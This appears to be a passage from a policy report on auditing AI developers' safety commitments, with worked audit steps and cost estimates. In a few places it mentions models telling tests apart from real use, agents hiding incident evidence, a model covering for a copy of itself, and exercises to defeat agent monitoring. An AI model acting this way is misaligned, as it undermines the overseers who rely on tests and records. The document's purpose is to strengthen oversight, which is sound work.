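| Test models before internal use | Compare test dates with the first recorded use | Computing and access logs for every model | Staff use an undeclared version, or run a quick, easy test to create a log entry |
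| Act when a model reaches a threshold | Compare each decision with the original scores and a threshold fixed beforehand, then interview the people who decided | All results, including abandoned tests, and private interviews | Testers make too little effort for any model to reach the threshold |
| Protect model weights | Copy the access list without warning and re-perform a sample of approvals | Read-only access to permissions and their history | A second copy of the weights sits on a system the auditor doesn't know about |
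| Report incidents | Search raw records for incidents missing from the company's log | Agents' transcripts, alerts and staff messages | The company defines "incident" narrowly, or the agents hide the evidence |
| Slow development | Compare computing use with the plans made before the promise | Training logs, budgets and confirmation from suppliers | The company gets more progress from each hour of computing, or moves work to a partner |

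Security promises are the easiest to audit, because auditors already check access controls in other industries. A promise to act when a model's test score reaches a set threshold is harder to audit. A company that tests weakly never has to act, and its records will still be consistent. An auditor could have someone else try to get a higher score from the same model, but the result would reflect the skill of the company's testers as well as their honesty.

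Verifying promises to slow AI development has become urgent. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. In a September essay quoted by Gyges, Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any commitment to pace development. But an auditor can't verify a slowdown without a baseline. A company that already planned to use 60 units of computing next quarter could announce a cut from 100 to 60 and change nothing. The auditor would need the computing budget the company approved before anyone proposed the promise.

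An auditor would also need to know what the company had promised to slow. A promise to cap computing is much easier to audit than one to cap progress, because computing use is fairly easy to measure. The pace of progress is harder to measure, and METR's estimate of it at Anthropic was very uncertain. However, a company can get round a cap on computing more easily, by training more efficiently.

### One promise worked through

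Suppose a developer promises to "test every major model before internal use". The company could escape this promise by deciding that an inconvenient model wasn't major, so the auditor first agrees on definitions with the company, which publishes them. A major model is any version that took more than a stated amount of computing to train, or that more than 50 employees can use. Internal use begins when anyone outside the training and testing teams, or any AI agent, first gives the model a task. Testing means completing a named set of tests, with a fixed time limit for each attempt, and having a named person read the results.

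The safety team hands over a list of 12 models it tested during the year. The auditor builds her own list from the training logs and the system that controls which models staff can use, and finds 14 that meet the definition. Engineers had been writing software with the other two for weeks, and nobody had tested them. She then compares dates for the 12 tested models and finds that staff began using one of them four days before its tests finished.

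This check takes little enough work to cover every model, but it shows only that a test of some kind took place. To check the quality of the tests, she picks four of the 12 at random and has them run again with the same versions, tasks and time limits. If the company had skimped on three of the 12, she would have a 75 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. She also has the tests re-run on the model that came closest to a danger threshold, but keeps that result separate because she didn't choose the model at random.

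In one re-run, the model solved 116 of 200 hacking tasks (58 per cent), compared with the 82 (41 per cent) the company had reported. If nothing had changed between the two runs, chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times. The original log shows that the first score was lower because testers had stopped each attempt after ten minutes, although the agreed limit was an hour.

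In the same week, before managers can settle on an explanation, she privately interviews 15 people she has chosen from the staff directory and the access records. They include testers, engineers who used the models early, and two people who have since changed teams. The company has released them all from their confidentiality agreements for the interviews. She asks each person when they first used a particular model and what happened the last time its tests weren't ready.

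Three people say that when a project is running late, testers do a "quick version" so that work can begin, then complete the rest later if there is time. The auditor could not have learned from the re-run whether the ten-minute limit was a mistake or a routine. She goes back to the logs for every project that ran late and finds two more shortened tests.

The company could still defeat all three checks. If it trained a model on computers whose logs she never saw, the model would be missing from her list and therefore from her sample, and the few people who knew about it might say nothing. She could make such a model harder to hide by asking the company's suppliers how much computing they provided. The re-run would also fail if the model could distinguish tests from ordinary use, because it would behave just as well the second time.

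### What checking costs in other fields

The best cost figures come from audits of American companies' financial controls. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined growing companies that lost their exemption from having an auditor test their controls. Their audit fees rose that year by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent. GAO used the rise as a proxy for the cost of the control audit because auditors don't bill for it separately. It warns that its sample of 98 companies doesn't represent all listed firms.

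Companies spend more on preparing for the audit than that figure suggests. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue above $10 billion spent an average of about $1.8 million a year on internal work to comply with the act. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, but the board's officials said its standards had not changed since 2007. Thomson Reuters reports that the chief executive of Arcutis, a drug company founded in 2016, told Congress the company had spent $11 million on control audits.

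Whether companies get their money's worth is less clear. One study that GAO reviewed looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls of only 34 per cent of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. At the same hearing, an academic named Cunningham said that "compliance is not the same as accuracy", because a company with strong controls can still misreport its finances.

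High costs can also lead to exemptions that weaken the rule. Congress exempted smaller companies from control audits in 2010 and many newer ones in 2012. According to Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes*, the SEC has proposed a change that could exempt many more.

Supervising the auditors costs money too. The PCAOB (2025) approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026. Listed companies and brokers pay $306 million of it through a levy, according to CFO Dive. Thomson Reuters puts the board's travel costs at $15.9 million, 93 per cent of it for inspections.

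A workplace inspection costs far less, about $3,400 in the OSHA study by Johnson, Levine and Toffel. An inspector can see an unguarded machine in a minute, but an AI auditor may need weeks to find out whether a model could help someone break into a bank.

### What AI evaluators cost

Outside assessments of AI developers have taken from a few staff-weeks to about a hundred. A staff-week is one person working full-time for a week.

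| Assessment | People and time | Approximate staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | One person for three weeks | 3 |
| The similar exercise at OpenAI | Two people for three weeks | 6 |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | The equivalent of 2.5 people for 11 weeks | 28 |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Up to 104 |

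The last figure assumes everyone works full-time on the project, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does not guarantee. Evaluators' time is expensive because AI companies want to hire the same people. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. In November 2025, METR said it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work.

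Governments also pay for some testing. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up an American equivalent. Neither body's main job is to check whether companies keep their promises.

No one has published a price for an audit like the one in the worked example. The figures below are estimates based on the assessments above, and they assume that the company's logs are complete and easy to search.

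| Task in the worked example | Estimated staff-weeks |
|---|---|
| Agree on definitions and a list of controls | 3 |
| Build an independent list of models | 4 |
| Compare test dates with first use | 2 |
| Re-run tests on five models | 16 |
| Prepare, hold and follow up 15 interviews | 4 |
| Resolve disagreements and write the report | 5 |
| Total | 34 |

The audit could easily take anywhere from 20 to 60 staff-weeks. The re-runs take the most staff time and are the hardest part to predict. Without them, the audit would take about 18 staff-weeks, but the auditor would find out about the ten-minute limit only if someone mentioned it in an interview.

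Thirty-four staff-weeks would cost between about $210,000 and $370,000 at the pay METR advertises, assuming 46 working weeks a year and excluding overheads and computing. That is close to the median rise in fees that GAO found for control audits, and trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

By the same rough method, an industry of ten developers would need about 44 full-time auditors if checking each of the six commitments in the matching table took 34 staff-weeks a year at each developer. Their combined pay would be roughly $13 million to $22 million, at most about 6 per cent of the PCAOB's budget. Recruiting these auditors would be harder than funding them, because so few people do such work full-time.

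### Costs other than money

An auditor who can read a developer's security records could leak them, or someone could steal them from the auditor. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a case in which someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

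Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both near misses. Developers can reduce the risk by making auditors work on company computers, recording every file they open and keeping the model's weights out of reach. The auditor in the worked example doesn't need access to the weights, because the company can run the tests on its own machines while the auditor watches.

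Delay may cost a developer more than everything else combined. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, holding it back four weeks for a re-run would postpone about $92 million of revenue, hundreds of times the auditor's pay. The company would recover some of that later, but it might lose customers to a competitor. Auditing after release avoids the delay, but a skipped test would then be found only when the model is in use. A reasonable compromise would be to compare the dates before every release, which takes hours once the logs are set up, and leave most re-runs until afterwards.

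Staff also lose time, since engineers have to explain their logs and lawyers may want to read each document before the auditor does. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and carrying out an internal review first, so that the company can fix problems early. An internal review would save money and probably improve compliance, but it would also let a company that complies only on paper practise for the audit. An auditor should therefore ask for the internal review's original findings and check how the company operated in the months before that review began.

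Audits also take scarce experts away from other work. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who said that independent evaluators and the companies' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to build new tests fast enough and respond to all of developers' claims. An expert who spends a month comparing dates has less time to design tests for the next model. Accountants could do the date comparisons and many of the interviews, which is the best argument for the mixed teams that Homewood and colleagues propose.

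Finally, an auditor may wrongly accuse an honest company. Suppose that 5 of 100 commitments are hollow, and that a check catches 80 per cent of the hollow ones but also fails 5 per cent of the sound ones. It would catch four hollow commitments and fail about five sound ones, so more than half of the auditor's accusations would be false. If the auditor accused a company only when a commitment failed two independent checks of this accuracy, one sound commitment in 400 would lead to an accusation, but 36 per cent of hollow commitments would escape, up from 20 per cent.

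Letting the company respond before publication would also prevent mistakes, provided it could correct facts but not rewrite the conclusions. In the coal-dust case, for example, the mine operators had a possible innocent explanation for the spots on their filters.

### Using AI to read every record

Some checks involve too many records for people to read. Reading all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for break-ins would take about 22,000 people a year, at five minutes per transcript. Anthropic used an automated scan and Claude instead. People alone could have read only a tiny sample, which would probably have missed the four incidents.

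AI can therefore make it affordable, though not always cheap, to check every alert, permission or transcript. For its Hugging Face investigation, METR received free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, more than the estimated pay for the whole worked example. Simple comparisons should cost far less, since ordinary software can find every model that was first used before its last test. Financial executives told GAO that auditors have to test a company's new compliance technology in its first year, which adds to the cost before any savings appear.

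AI readers make mistakes, as METR's did in that investigation, and some mistakes are hard to notice. A developer's own model might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself, so an auditor would do better to use another company's model, if the developer will let that model read the records.

She can measure how well the reader works by planting made-up incidents among the real records. If she plants 50 and the reader finds 45, it probably catches between 79 and 96 per cent of incidents like those, though it may do worse with kinds she didn't think of. She also has to allow for false alarms. If the reader wrongly flags 1 per cent of a million alerts, one person spending five minutes on each of those 10,000 would need about 21 weeks of full-time work to clear them.
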